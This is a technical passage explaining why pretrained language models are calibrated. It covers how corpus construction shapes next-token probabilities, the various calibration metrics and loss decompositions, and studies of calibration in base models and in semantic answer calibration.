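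Dawid also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to pass every such calibration check. Oakes (1985) replied that she can be wrong about this, and gave an example where it rains with probability 0.8 whenever she announces 0.3. We can only tell whether a forecaster is calibrated by comparing her forecasts with outcomes.

We can also compare two models by log loss without a true p, because we can measure their average loss on held-out text. The minimum expected loss is the entropy of the text, which does depend on p, so we don't know how far the better model is from that minimum.

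### A mixture of sources

If p is a frequency in a pool of documents, it depends on what the developers put in the pool. Suppose that half of the occurrences of "The capital of Australia is" come from an encyclopedia, which continues with Canberra 95% of the time, and half from a forum, which does so 45% of the time. Canberra then follows 70% of the time overall, although neither source has that frequency. If the developers sample the encyclopedia four times as often, it supplies 80% of the occurrences, and Canberra follows 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of the time. The prediction with the lowest expected loss rises from 70% to 85%, although the capital of Australia is the same.

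In general, with s standing for the source of a document,

p(y | x) = Σ_s P(s | x) p(y | x, s)

P(s | x) is the share of the occurrences of context x that come from source s. Bayes' rule gives this share:

P(s | x) = w_s p(x | s) / Σ_r w_r p(x | r)

Here w_s is the source's weight in the corpus, p(x | s) is the frequency of the context within that source, and the sum runs over all sources r. A source therefore counts for more if the developers sample it more heavily or the context is more common in it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes the same idea more generally, with a hidden variable for each document that changes which words are likely to follow the same text.

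Earlier words in the context can show who is writing. Suppose the sentence comes after "hey guys", and that this greeting is nine times as common before the sentence on the forum as in the encyclopedia. Or suppose it comes after a footnote number, which is nine times as common in the encyclopedia. If these cues matter only because they point to the source, the best predictions are as follows:

| Context | Sampling of the encyclopedia | Share from encyclopedia | Best probability for Canberra |
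|---|---|---|---|
| The five words alone | normal | 50% | 70% |
| The five words alone | four times as often | 80% | 85% |
| After "hey guys" | normal | 10% | 50% |
| After "hey guys" | four times as often | 31% | 60% |
| After a footnote number | normal | 90% | 90% |

The sampling weights matter most when the source is unclear from the context. If the context proves that the writer is on the forum, the best probability is 45% regardless of the weights.

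*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) showed that evidence about a text's source changes a real model's answers. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document's web domain appeared in front of its text. The resulting model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 54.7% of the questions in a commonsense test with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain in front, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Its generated text was also less toxic when it started from Wikipedia's domain. Adding a suitable domain to each of ten tests raised this model's score by 0.5 points on average, but raised the score of an ordinary model, trained without domains, by only 0.1 points.

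### How building the corpus changes p

Let r(x, y) be the factor by which some step in preparing the data multiplies the scored occurrences of token y after context x. Removing half of them gives 0.5, and sampling them twice gives 2. The best prediction after the step is

p′(y | x) = r(x, y) p(y | x) / Σ_v r(x, v) p(v | x)

A step changes p if and only if it affects some continuations of a context more than others.

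Deduplication is an example. Suppose that 400 of the encyclopedia's 475 sentences naming Canberra come from copies of one article on different websites. If the developers keep one copy, 601 occurrences remain, 301 of them with Canberra, and the best probability falls from 70% to 50%. Both figures are correct frequencies, the first among pages on the web and the second among distinct texts.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the developers of a family of open models from Swiss universities assembled 15 trillion tokens of training text. They dropped text from websites whose robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may collect, blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the text dated from 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. From general web text in nine languages, they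 removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. For 20 widely used languages other than English, quality filters kept the best third of the documents at first and the best tenth later. If encyclopedias pass such filters more often than forums do, the best probability for Canberra goes up.

Email addresses in ordinary web text were also replaced with a placeholder, so after "write to me at", the model's best prediction may be that placeholder, which no author typed.

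The mixture also changed during training. Code made up about 3% of the data for the first stage and 8% for the fourth. So p differed from stage to stage, and log loss favoured a different distribution at the end of the run than at the start. The average loss jumped when the mixture changed, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others.

Leaving tokens out of the loss can also change p. The Apertus training run left out 2% of tokens, chosen by a hash of a 50-token window, to keep the model from memorizing passages word for word. If the selection depends only on the context, every continuation is equally likely to count toward the loss, so p stays the same wherever the model is still scored. However, the model never learns the skipped tokens of a unique passage from that passage. The model rarely recited even passages that occurred 128 times in the data.

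Apertus also never scored the end-of-document token. This does change p, since r is 0 for that token and 1 for the others. The best prediction becomes the distribution of next tokens among documents that continue, so log loss doesn't train the model to predict where a text ends.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine. They used a classifier to find medical tokens in educational web text, and either left those tokens out of the loss or also hid them from the model. The resulting models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and about as well in other subjects. Some of their answers to medical questions were fluent but false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer and heart disease.

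### Text frequencies and facts

Even with an agreed pool and no filtering, p describes what people write, so it matches the facts only as far as the text does. Kalai and colleagues note that any large corpus contains errors and half-truths. True statements can also mislead. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

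Wagner and Abend also use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If writers watch the tosses and report every result, "heads" appears in 60% of the reports. If they predict tosses they haven't seen, and want to be right as often as possible, they always write "heads", and the best next-token probability for "heads" is 100%. A model can therefore match p exactly and still make false claims. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, accordingly expect pretraining to give calibrated confidence on a task only when the training data are representative of that task.

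## From true probabilities to calibration on average

A model that output the true distribution p in every context would be calibrated under every definition in use. No trained model does this, yet base models are well calibrated on next tokens, and a small network can be nearly as well calibrated as a large one. Closeness to p therefore can't fully explain their calibration. The rest of the explanation is that a simple change can usually lower a miscalibrated model's log loss, and training tends to find such changes.

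### Kinds of calibration

Every definition of calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over some group of predictions. Next-token predictions can be grouped in several natural ways, because each one contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Confidence calibration concerns only the top token, the one with the highest probability. Among all contexts in which the model gives its top token a probability of c, that token must come next in a share c of cases. Classwise calibration applies the test to every token separately. Among all contexts in which the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.2, Sydney must come next 20% of the time, whether or not it is the top token. The same must hold for every other token and probability. In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed full calibration, which pools the tokens. Among all pairs of a context and a token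 to which the model gives probability c, the token must come next in a share c of the pairs. They argue that this suits language models better than a test of the top token, since generation usually samples from the whole distribution.

The Canberra example, with true frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over 1,000 occurrences, shows how the definitions differ.

| Model's probabilities for Canberra / Sydney / Melbourne | Confidence | Full | Classwise |
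|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | calibrated | calibrated | calibrated |
| 0.7 / 0.15 / 0.15 | calibrated | calibrated | not calibrated |
| 0.7 / 0.25 / 0.05 | calibrated | not calibrated | not calibrated |
| 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | not calibrated | not calibrated | not calibrated |

The model in the second row assigns a probability of 0.15 to each of 2,000 pairs of an occurrence and a city. The city follows in 300 of them, exactly 15%, although Sydney follows more often than the model predicts and Melbourne less often. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes this weakness of pooling, where overconfident scores for some outcomes can offset underconfident scores for others.

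Classwise calibration implies full calibration, because if each token's predicted probabilities match its frequencies, the probabilities pooled over all tokens do too. For probabilities above one half, full and confidence calibration are the same test, since only the top token can have a probability that high. A stricter definition than any in the table groups contexts by the model's entire predicted distribution and requires the next tokens in each group to follow that distribution.

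### Why the true probabilities pass every test

Suppose we choose a set of pairs (x, v), each a context and a token, without looking at what came next. The model's average probability over the set is the average of q(v | x), and the expected share of pairs in which v does come next is the average of p(v | x). If q = p, these averages are equal for any such set.

Each definition of calibration uses sets of context-token pairs to which the model assigns the same probability c. Confidence calibration includes only the model's top token for each context, classwise calibration includes only pairs with one fixed token, and full calibration includes all pairs. These sets depend only on the contexts and the model's predictions, so a model that reports the true probabilities p is calibrated in all three senses, apart from chance deviations in a finite sample.

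A calibrated model need not report the true probabilities. A language model that always reported each token's frequency in the corpus would be calibrated in every sense, like Dawid's forecaster who gives the same forecast every day, but it would be of little use because it would ignore the context.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, for example ten bins of equal width, and compares two averages in each bin. For confidence calibration, these are the average probability of the top token, conf_m, and the share of cases in which that token came next, acc_m. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_m in each bin:

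ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|

The model that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has all 1,000 predictions in one bin and an ECE of |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Classwise ECE adds up the gaps for each token and divides by the vocabulary size. Full-ECE is Liu, Zhang and colleagues' measure of full calibration. For each bin, it takes the total probability the model gave to the tokens in it and subtracts the number of them that occurred. It then adds up the absolute differences and divides by the number of predictions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same model has a classwise ECE of 0.000004 and a Full-ECE of 0.4, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula.

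The choice of bins also affects ECE. Suppose that half the predictions in a bin are 0.99 and come true 90% of the time, while the other half are 0.91 and always come true. The average prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.95, so the errors cancel. Narrower bins would separate the two halves, but each bin would contain fewer predictions, making its measured frequency noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.5 a hundred times, the measured frequency will typically be off by about four percentage points through chance alone, and ECE counts that as error. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which takes the largest number of bins for which the measured frequency still rises from each bin to the next.

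The shortage of data is worst for classwise ECE. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. They then computed classwise ECE and Full-ECE with seven numbers of bins, from 5 to 500, for models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Across these bin counts, the standard deviation of classwise ECE was 41% of its average for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. For Full-ECE, it was about 8% of the average for both models.

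Full-ECE is this stable because it puts almost the whole vocabulary in one bin. With ten equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so one token that the model overestimates at 0.05 can offset hundreds that it underestimates at 0.0001. Full-ECE is therefore a poor measure of calibration on rare tokens, while log loss is especially sensitive to errors on them.

### Calibration and refinement

A model's log loss reflects both whether its probabilities match frequencies and how well it tells contexts apart. Take all the contexts in which the model reports the same distribution q, and let C be the distribution of the tokens that follow them. Within this group the next token follows C and the report is q, so the expected loss is H(C) + KL(C ‖ q), by the same algebra that proves log loss strictly proper. Averaging over groups gives

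average log loss = E[KL(C ‖ q)] + E[H(C)]

The first term, the calibration loss, is zero only if the model's distribution matches the frequencies in every group. The second, the refinement loss, is how unpredictable the next token is to someone who knows only the model's predicted distribution. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) credits the split to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) and proves it for any proper loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the equivalents for the Brier score, where squared distance replaces the KL divergence and the Gini index, Σ_v C(v)(1 − C(v)), replaces the entropy.

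Part of the refinement loss is unavoidable. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a further split by Kull and Flach (2015), which separates the entropy of the text from a grouping loss, the cost of treating contexts alike when their true probabilities differ. Subtracting the entropy from both sides leaves

excess loss = E[KL(C ‖ q)] + E[KL(p ‖ C)]

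*Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a small example in which a log loss of 1.12 splits into a calibration loss of 0.29, a grouping loss of 0.19 and an irreducible loss of 0.64. Recalibration alone would therefore reduce the log loss to 0.83.

The two parts of the excess can move in opposite directions. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and a token follows the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. One forecaster assigns the token a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, and another assigns it 0.97 in the first and 0.03 in the second.

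| Forecast | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.378 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The first forecaster is calibrated, because the token follows half the time when she says 0.5. The second is off by seven percentage points in both contexts but has a much lower loss, because she can tell the contexts apart. A model that moved from the first row to the second during training would become less calibrated while almost halving its log loss, so a lower loss need not mean better calibration.

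The split does limit the ECE. The calibration loss can't exceed the excess loss, so by Pinsker's inequality a small excess loss guarantees a small ECE. For real language models, this limit is too loose to be useful. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a formula to the losses of 73 pretraining runs and estimated that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would reach 1.22 nats per token. The same formula gives a loss of about 2.0 nats for a model with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If 1.22 is close to the entropy of the text, that model has an excess loss of 0.8 nats, and Pinsker's inequality allows an ECE as high as 0.6. The paper measured ECEs between 0.004 and 0.006 for models of seven sizes.

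When the split is applied to whole distributions, each group contains a single context, because a language model almost never reports exactly the same 100,000 probabilities twice. C then equals p, and the entire excess counts as calibration loss. The split becomes informative when applied to one question at a time, such as whether the next token is Sydney, because the model then gives the same or nearly the same probability in many contexts.

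### What holds when training settles

Training stops making progress when no small change to the weights lowers the average loss. At such a stationary point, the derivative of the average loss with respect to every weight is zero, even if the model's probabilities are far from p. Some of these zero-derivative conditions directly constrain the model's probabilities.

Suppose first that the network can multiply all its logits by a common factor. Language models can, because the logits come from a final layer of weights, and scaling those weights scales every logit. For a single context, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the logit z_v is q(v | x) − p(v | x). A small change in the common factor moves each logit in proportion to z_v, so at a stationary point

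E_x Σ_v [q(v | x) − p(v | x)] z_v = 0

where E_x is the average over training contexts. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that context, so in each context

entropy of q = −Σ_v q(v | x) z_v + ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

expected log loss = −Σ_v p(v | x) z_v + ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

The model's entropy and its log loss differ by the sum that averages to zero, so their averages are equal. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) derived this identity in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* as a special case of a result about models that learn from other models.

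The overconfident model in the Canberra example violates it. Its probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 nats, but its loss is 0.97. If we could only rescale its logits, the best factor would be 0.533, which gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 and makes entropy and loss both 0.819. The rescaled model is calibrated in the confidence sense but not in the classwise or full senses, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor can't separate two cities with equal logits.

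Since the loss is the entropy of the text plus the excess, the identity also means that a model's average entropy exceeds the text's by exactly the excess. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that a model unable to match its target ends up too uncertain on average, not overconfident. The identity would hold in each context if a network could rescale its logits there without affecting other contexts, but the argument for an ordinary network covers only the average.

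Suppose the final layer adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to each token's logit. The derivative of the average log loss with respect to Sydney's bias is the average of q(Sydney | x) − p(Sydney | x). At a stationary point this derivative is zero, so Sydney's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the training text, and the same is true of every other token.

Many language models have no such bias, but the weights of the final layer give a more general result. This layer receives a list of numbers that describe the context, and each token's logit is a weighted sum of them. If e_j(x) is one of these numbers, the stationary condition for Sydney's weight on it is

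E_x [q(Sydney | x) − p(Sydney | x)] e_j(x) = 0

If some e_j is nearly constant, it acts as a bias. If some e_j is 1 in French contexts and 0 elsewhere, the model's average probability for the token "Sydney" in French contexts equals the token's frequency there. More generally, the model's errors on each token average to zero when weighted by any feature that the last layer can use.

These are conditions on averages, and a model can meet some of them without being calibrated. The forecaster who says 0.97 and 0.03 has an average forecast of 0.5, which matches the token's frequency over the two contexts, but the average entropy of her forecasts is 0.13 nats, well below her loss of 0.378. Multiplying her logits by 0.63 would change the forecasts to 0.9 and 0.1, so a network that could rescale its logits would not converge to 0.97 and 0.03.

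### Testing the identity on real models

Developers usually stop pretraining before the loss has fully settled, and many add a penalty on large weights that shifts the stationary point, so average entropy need not equal average log loss in practice. Zucchet and Linderman compared the two in two families of open models with public training data, OLMo 2 (four sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters) and Pythia (eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion). They averaged entropy and log loss over about two million training tokens per checkpoint. For Pythia, they took tokens from the beginning, the middle and near the end of the training stream. In both families, average entropy was close to average loss, so the larger models, which have lower loss, also have lower entropy.

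The result applies to contexts from the text a model trained on, not to text that the model generates itself.

### The post-processing argument

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers an outcome y that is either 0 or 1 and a predictor f that gives the probability of 1. A post-processing function κ replaces the predictor's output with another number, without using the context again. The paper proves that for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function lowers its expected loss.

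Suppose first that f is calibrated. When f outputs 0.7, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.7, so under a strictly proper loss, replacing 0.7 with any other number raises the expected loss. Conversely, suppose that when f outputs 0.9, the outcome is 1 only 70% of the time. Then replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the expected loss. Neither argument requires f to be close to the true probabilities. No such replacement improves the forecaster that predicts 0.5 in both contexts, because any function must map 0.5 to the same number in both.

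A network can't apply arbitrary functions to its output, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for simple ones. For log loss, they let the function act on the logit t = ln[f/(1 − f)], adding an adjustment of at most 4 in size that changes by at most one unit for each unit of t. The largest reduction in expected loss that such a function can achieve is the post-processing gap. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, smCE, the largest absolute value of E[(y − f) η(t)] over weighting functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1/4. The weighting functions replace bins, and the requirement that they vary slowly prevents the measure from jumping when a forecast moves slightly. The two are related by

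2 · smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 4 · smCE

For example, if no simple adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, a nearly calibrated model can't gain much from such an adjustment. For the forecaster who says 0.97 and 0.03, the smooth calibration error is 0.061, which implies that the best simple adjustment lowers the loss by between 0.007 and 0.24 nats. The actual reduction is 0.053 nats.

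The theorem concerns yes-or-no outcomes, but the argument also applies to each token in a large vocabulary. Raising Sydney's logit increases the probability of Sydney but leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged. The full log loss therefore changes by the same amount as the log loss for whether the next token is Sydney. If no adjustment of Sydney's logit based on Sydney's probability alone can lower the loss, the predictions for Sydney are calibrated. If this is true of every token, the model is classwise calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) builds on the same theory to explain calibration in the meanings of whole answers.

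### A model that minimizes log loss and is miscalibrated

Minimizing log loss within a restricted family of models does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which predicts a 0-or-1 outcome from a number x by passing a linear function of x through a sigmoid, the two-outcome version of softmax. Half of their data have outcome 0 and x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

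The best logistic regression multiplies x by about 1.45 to get the logit. Its forecast rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, while the true probability stays at 0.5. When it forecasts 70%, the outcome is 1 half the time, and when it forecasts 85%, the outcome is always 1. Its log loss is 0.42 nats, compared with 0.35 for the true probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69 nats.

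The regression has a bias and can rescale its logit, so by the previous derivation its average forecast equals the frequency of 1 and its average entropy equals its average loss. It is still miscalibrated because the correction it needs is a curve, flat in the middle and steep at the sides, and shifting and rescaling the logit can only make a linear correction.

A deep network can represent such a curve with a few additional layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that if an easy correction could noticeably lower the loss, developers would already have added a layer to make it, or training would have found it without one. They also prove that if a training method minimizes squared loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity, and applying a simple correction adds at most one unit, then the trained model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. No one has shown that ordinary training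 behaves like this method, and Błasiok and colleagues describe their intuition about it as speculative.

The argument also requires that the model can't improve its loss on new text, rather than on its training text. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss had little to do with their loss on new images, and many were badly overconfident. A language model that sees most documents once has nearly the same loss on training text and new text, which may be why pretraining calibrates it while the older training methods didn't calibrate the image classifiers.

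### Measurements on base models

The early measurements fit the theory, though they are now mainly of historical interest because their models are small by today's standards. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the eight Pythia models on 100,000 samples from held-out parts of the Pile, the models' training corpus. The test compared the model's predicted token at a random position in each sample with the actual token. With ten bins, the ECE was below 0.1 for every model and differed little between the smallest and largest. That is a loose bound, since it allows the stated probabilities to be off by almost ten percentage points on average.

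Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining, with checkpoints at 256 and 512 steps and then at doubling intervals up to 143,000. Accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at first, then calibration stayed roughly constant while accuracy kept rising. They concluded that a model can be well calibrated while still fitting its data poorly. In terms of the split, the network removes most of its calibration loss early, since that takes only simple corrections, and learns to tell contexts apart during the rest of training.

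Liu and colleagues measured Full-ECE, with ten bins, at several stages in the training of Baichuan-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that it fell steadily. They take this as support for their measure, assuming that a good metric should improve as a model becomes more capable. But a model can become more capable without becoming better calibrated, so a steady fall doesn't show that Full-ECE is the better measure. The result doesn't contradict the plateau in Pythia, because Full-ECE counts the probabilities of all tokens and the other study looked only at the predicted token.

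The seven models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* each have an ECE of about 0.005, far below that ceiling. Across 21 bins, their confidence differed slightly from the observed frequencies only when it was very low or very high. This ECE measures calibration only for the top token.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* also tested what happens when the training target changes. It trained small student models, with 198 million parameters, to imitate a larger teacher model's predictions. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated on real text. Those trained only on the teacher's top token were overconfident, because a student trained only on "Canberra" never learns that "Sydney" follows 20% of the time. More training made their calibration on real text worse but improved their calibration as predictors of the teacher's top token. Training always matches a model's probabilities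 to the frequencies in its own target, and the paper explains that the top token is not an unbiased sample of the text.

### Errors that cancel

A model can be calibrated over all training contexts and still be wrong in individual ones. In the earlier example of two sources, Canberra follows 50% of the time when "hey guys" comes before the sentence and 90% of the time when a footnote number does. Suppose these two kinds of context are equally common and a small network can't use either cue. Its best prediction is 70% in both cases. Canberra then follows 70% of the time when the network predicts 70%, so the network can have an ECE of zero even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

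The features of the last layer limit which errors can cancel. If one feature were 1 after "hey guys" and 0 otherwise, the stationary condition would require Canberra's average probability after "hey guys" to be 50%, so errors there could not cancel against errors in other contexts. A larger network has more features, which may explain why refinement keeps improving long after overall calibration has levelled off.

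In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) measured where these errors occur. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on artificial text in which each word depends only on the two before it. They took the word frequencies from a collection of children's stories, so they knew the true distribution for every context. Among contexts equally common in training, the KL divergence grew with the number of plausible next words. The model typically erred by putting probability on words that never follow the context.

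Their theory gives several reasons. In a simplified model of the last layer, a context with k equally likely continuations uses about k times as much storage as a context with one. It also takes longer to learn. Because the model sees one sampled continuation at a time, sampling adds noise, which is zero when k = 1. When the researchers trained on the true distribution instead of sampled words, errors on highly ambiguous contexts shrank, while errors on predictable ones stayed about the same.

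Nobody knows p for real text, so Zucchet and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as a stand-in and compared the 1-billion-parameter version with it. The error was again larger in more ambiguous contexts, though less regularly. In some rare contexts the two models agreed closely because the next token was copied from earlier in the text. The larger model is an imperfect substitute for p, so this experiment shows where a small model differs from a large one and gives only indirect evidence about errors relative to the text.

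These errors are compatible with calibration on average. If a model gives a token a little probability in many contexts where it never follows, and the token's average probability equals its frequency, then the model must give it too little in the contexts where it does follow. Suppose Sydney follows one context in every thousand with probability 0.5 and never follows the others. If the model gives Sydney 0.0001 in each of the 999 others, it must give Sydney about 0.4 in the remaining context to be calibrated on average.

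The average also weights each context by how often it occurs, so rare groups of contexts can be badly calibrated with little effect on the total. A group that makes up a thousandth of the training contexts can be off by 20 percentage points and change the overall ECE by at most 0.02 points. The average is also over the text on which the model most recently trained. Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy matched log loss for the pretrained OLMo 2 models. After instruction tuning, the match held on the instruction data but no longer on the pretraining data.

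## Calibration of answers

Next-token calibration concerns one token at a time, but most answers take several tokens and can be worded in many ways. To find how likely a model is to answer "Canberra", we have to combine many next-token probabilities. The result is correct if all of those probabilities are exactly right, but it can be far off if they are only calibrated on average.

### Derived events

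A derived event is anything that is either true or false of a whole generated text, such as giving the answer Canberra, containing a date or running to more than a page. Its probability after a context x is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that count:

q(A | x) = Σ_{z in A} q(z | x)

Here A is the set of texts for which the event is true. By the chain rule, the probability q(z | x) of each text z is the product of its next-token probabilities.

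Researchers usually can't compute the total probability of all texts that give a particular answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of ten tokens. Instead, they sample many texts from the model and count how many give that answer. If 30 out of 50 texts name Canberra as Australia's capital, the estimated probability is 60%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

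If q equals p in every context, every text has the same probability under both distributions, and so does every set of texts. The model's probability for any derived event then equals the event's true frequency in the text. By the same argument as for single tokens, the model is therefore calibrated on every derived event, including those that nobody considered during training.

### Ten yes-or-no entries

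Suppose the training text contains machine inspection forms, each with ten entries that read yes or no. Half of the forms describe machines that always pass, so every entry is yes. The other half describe machines that pass each check at random 60% of the time. Nothing else on a form shows which kind of machine it describes. At each of the ten positions, 80% of the entries are yes.

A model that gives yes a probability of 80% at every entry is calibrated on these tokens in the confidence, classwise and full senses. It is badly wrong about whole forms:

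| Derived event | True share of forms | Model that always gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First entry is yes | 80% | 80% |
| First two entries agree | 76% | 68% |
| All ten entries are yes | 50% | 11% |
| Seven to nine entries are yes | 19% | 77% |
| Five or fewer entries are yes | 18% | 3% |

The model's probability of ten yeses is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The true share of machines with ten yeses is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10, or about 50%, because half of the machines never fail.

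The model goes wrong because it ignores the evidence in the earlier entries. A run of yeses suggests a machine that always passes, and a single no rules this out. After k yeses and no noes, the true probability that the next entry is yes is

(1 + 0.6^(k+1)) / (1 + 0.6^k)

The probability of a yes is 80% for the first entry, 85% after one yes, 93% after three and 99.6% after nine. After any no, it is 60%. The ten probabilities along a run of yeses multiply to 50%, which is the true share of such runs.

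Log loss favours the model that uses this evidence. The average loss per form is 5.00 nats for the model that always gives "yes" 80% and 4.04 nats for the true probabilities. The token calibration checks miss the difference because they group entries only by the model's stated probability. Dawid's version of the check lets an evaluator choose cases using anything that came earlier, so it would detect the difference. Among entries that follow at least one "no", "yes" appears 60% of the time, but the model gives it 80%. Only a model that reports p passes this check for every choice of contexts.

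Real language models use earlier text, so they don't make this mistake. But next-token calibration alone can't show that their answers are calibrated, so researchers have had to test answers separately.

### One answer in many wordings

Suppose that a model can give only five replies to the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Generated text | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.32 | Sydney |
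| Canberra | 0.25 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | Canberra |
| It's Sydney | 0.08 | Sydney |

Canberra is the most probable answer, with a total probability of 0.60, even though the most probable text is "Sydney". The first token's probability is also a poor estimate of the answer's probability. The first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.25, because replies that begin with "It's" or "The" state their answer later.

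An evaluator who reads off the probability of one string, such as "Canberra", gets a number that depends on how many other wordings the model might use. Wordings can also differ in detail. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the first president of the United States, which a model could answer with "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

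### Answers that fit in one token

Early research avoided the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways by using questions whose answers are single letters. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, listed the possible answers after each question, labelled them (A), (B), (C) and so on, and measured the model's probability for each letter. They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks. They used base models except in one short experiment.

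The largest models were well calibrated, even on a logical reasoning test that was hard for them and on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when five solved examples came before the question. Across tasks, the researchers found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration.

The result depended on the format. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial that the model see the options before choosing, because otherwise it would split its probability among paraphrases. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. With ordinary options, a model only needs to work out which one fits best, whereas "none of the above" requires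 it to judge whether each of the other options is right.

A true-or-false format worked better. The researchers showed the model a question with one proposed answer, either the correct one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probability was close to 0 or 1. When the model had generated the proposed answer itself, its probability for "true" was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated unless solved examples came first.

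OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known pair of calibration plots. OpenAI took part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. For the base model, the points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration, but after further training they were much farther from it. The plots cover only one test in one format, but they helped to spread the view that pretraining produces calibrated answers and later training makes them less calibrated.

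Next-token calibration partly explains these results. When a question is followed by lettered options, the next token is the letter of the answer, and in most exam papers and answer keys that letter is the correct one. This explanation doesn't cover questions that the model answers in its own words.

### Grouping texts by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, addresses such questions. It was accepted for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Its basic tool is a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and a generated text and returns one of a finite number of classes. In the example above, a suitable B would map "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" to the class Canberra. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, so each class is a derived event.

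The function turns the language model into a classifier. The model's prediction for a question is the most probable class, and its semantic confidence is the probability of that class. The prediction is correct if B maps the reference answer to the same class. A model is semantically calibrated if its predictions are correct 70% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

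B can group texts by any property, not only by meaning. For example, it could return the last digit of a text's length. A model can be calibrated for one choice of B and not for another, and the theory is meant to explain which choices give calibration.

### Miscalibration and avoidable loss

The explanation extends the post-processing argument of Błasiok and colleagues from single outcomes to whole texts. Take the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is 70%, and suppose that its top answer is right only 60% of the time. One way to correct the model is to multiply the probability of every text that gives the top answer by some factor e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With π for the semantic confidence, the log loss on the true text y becomes

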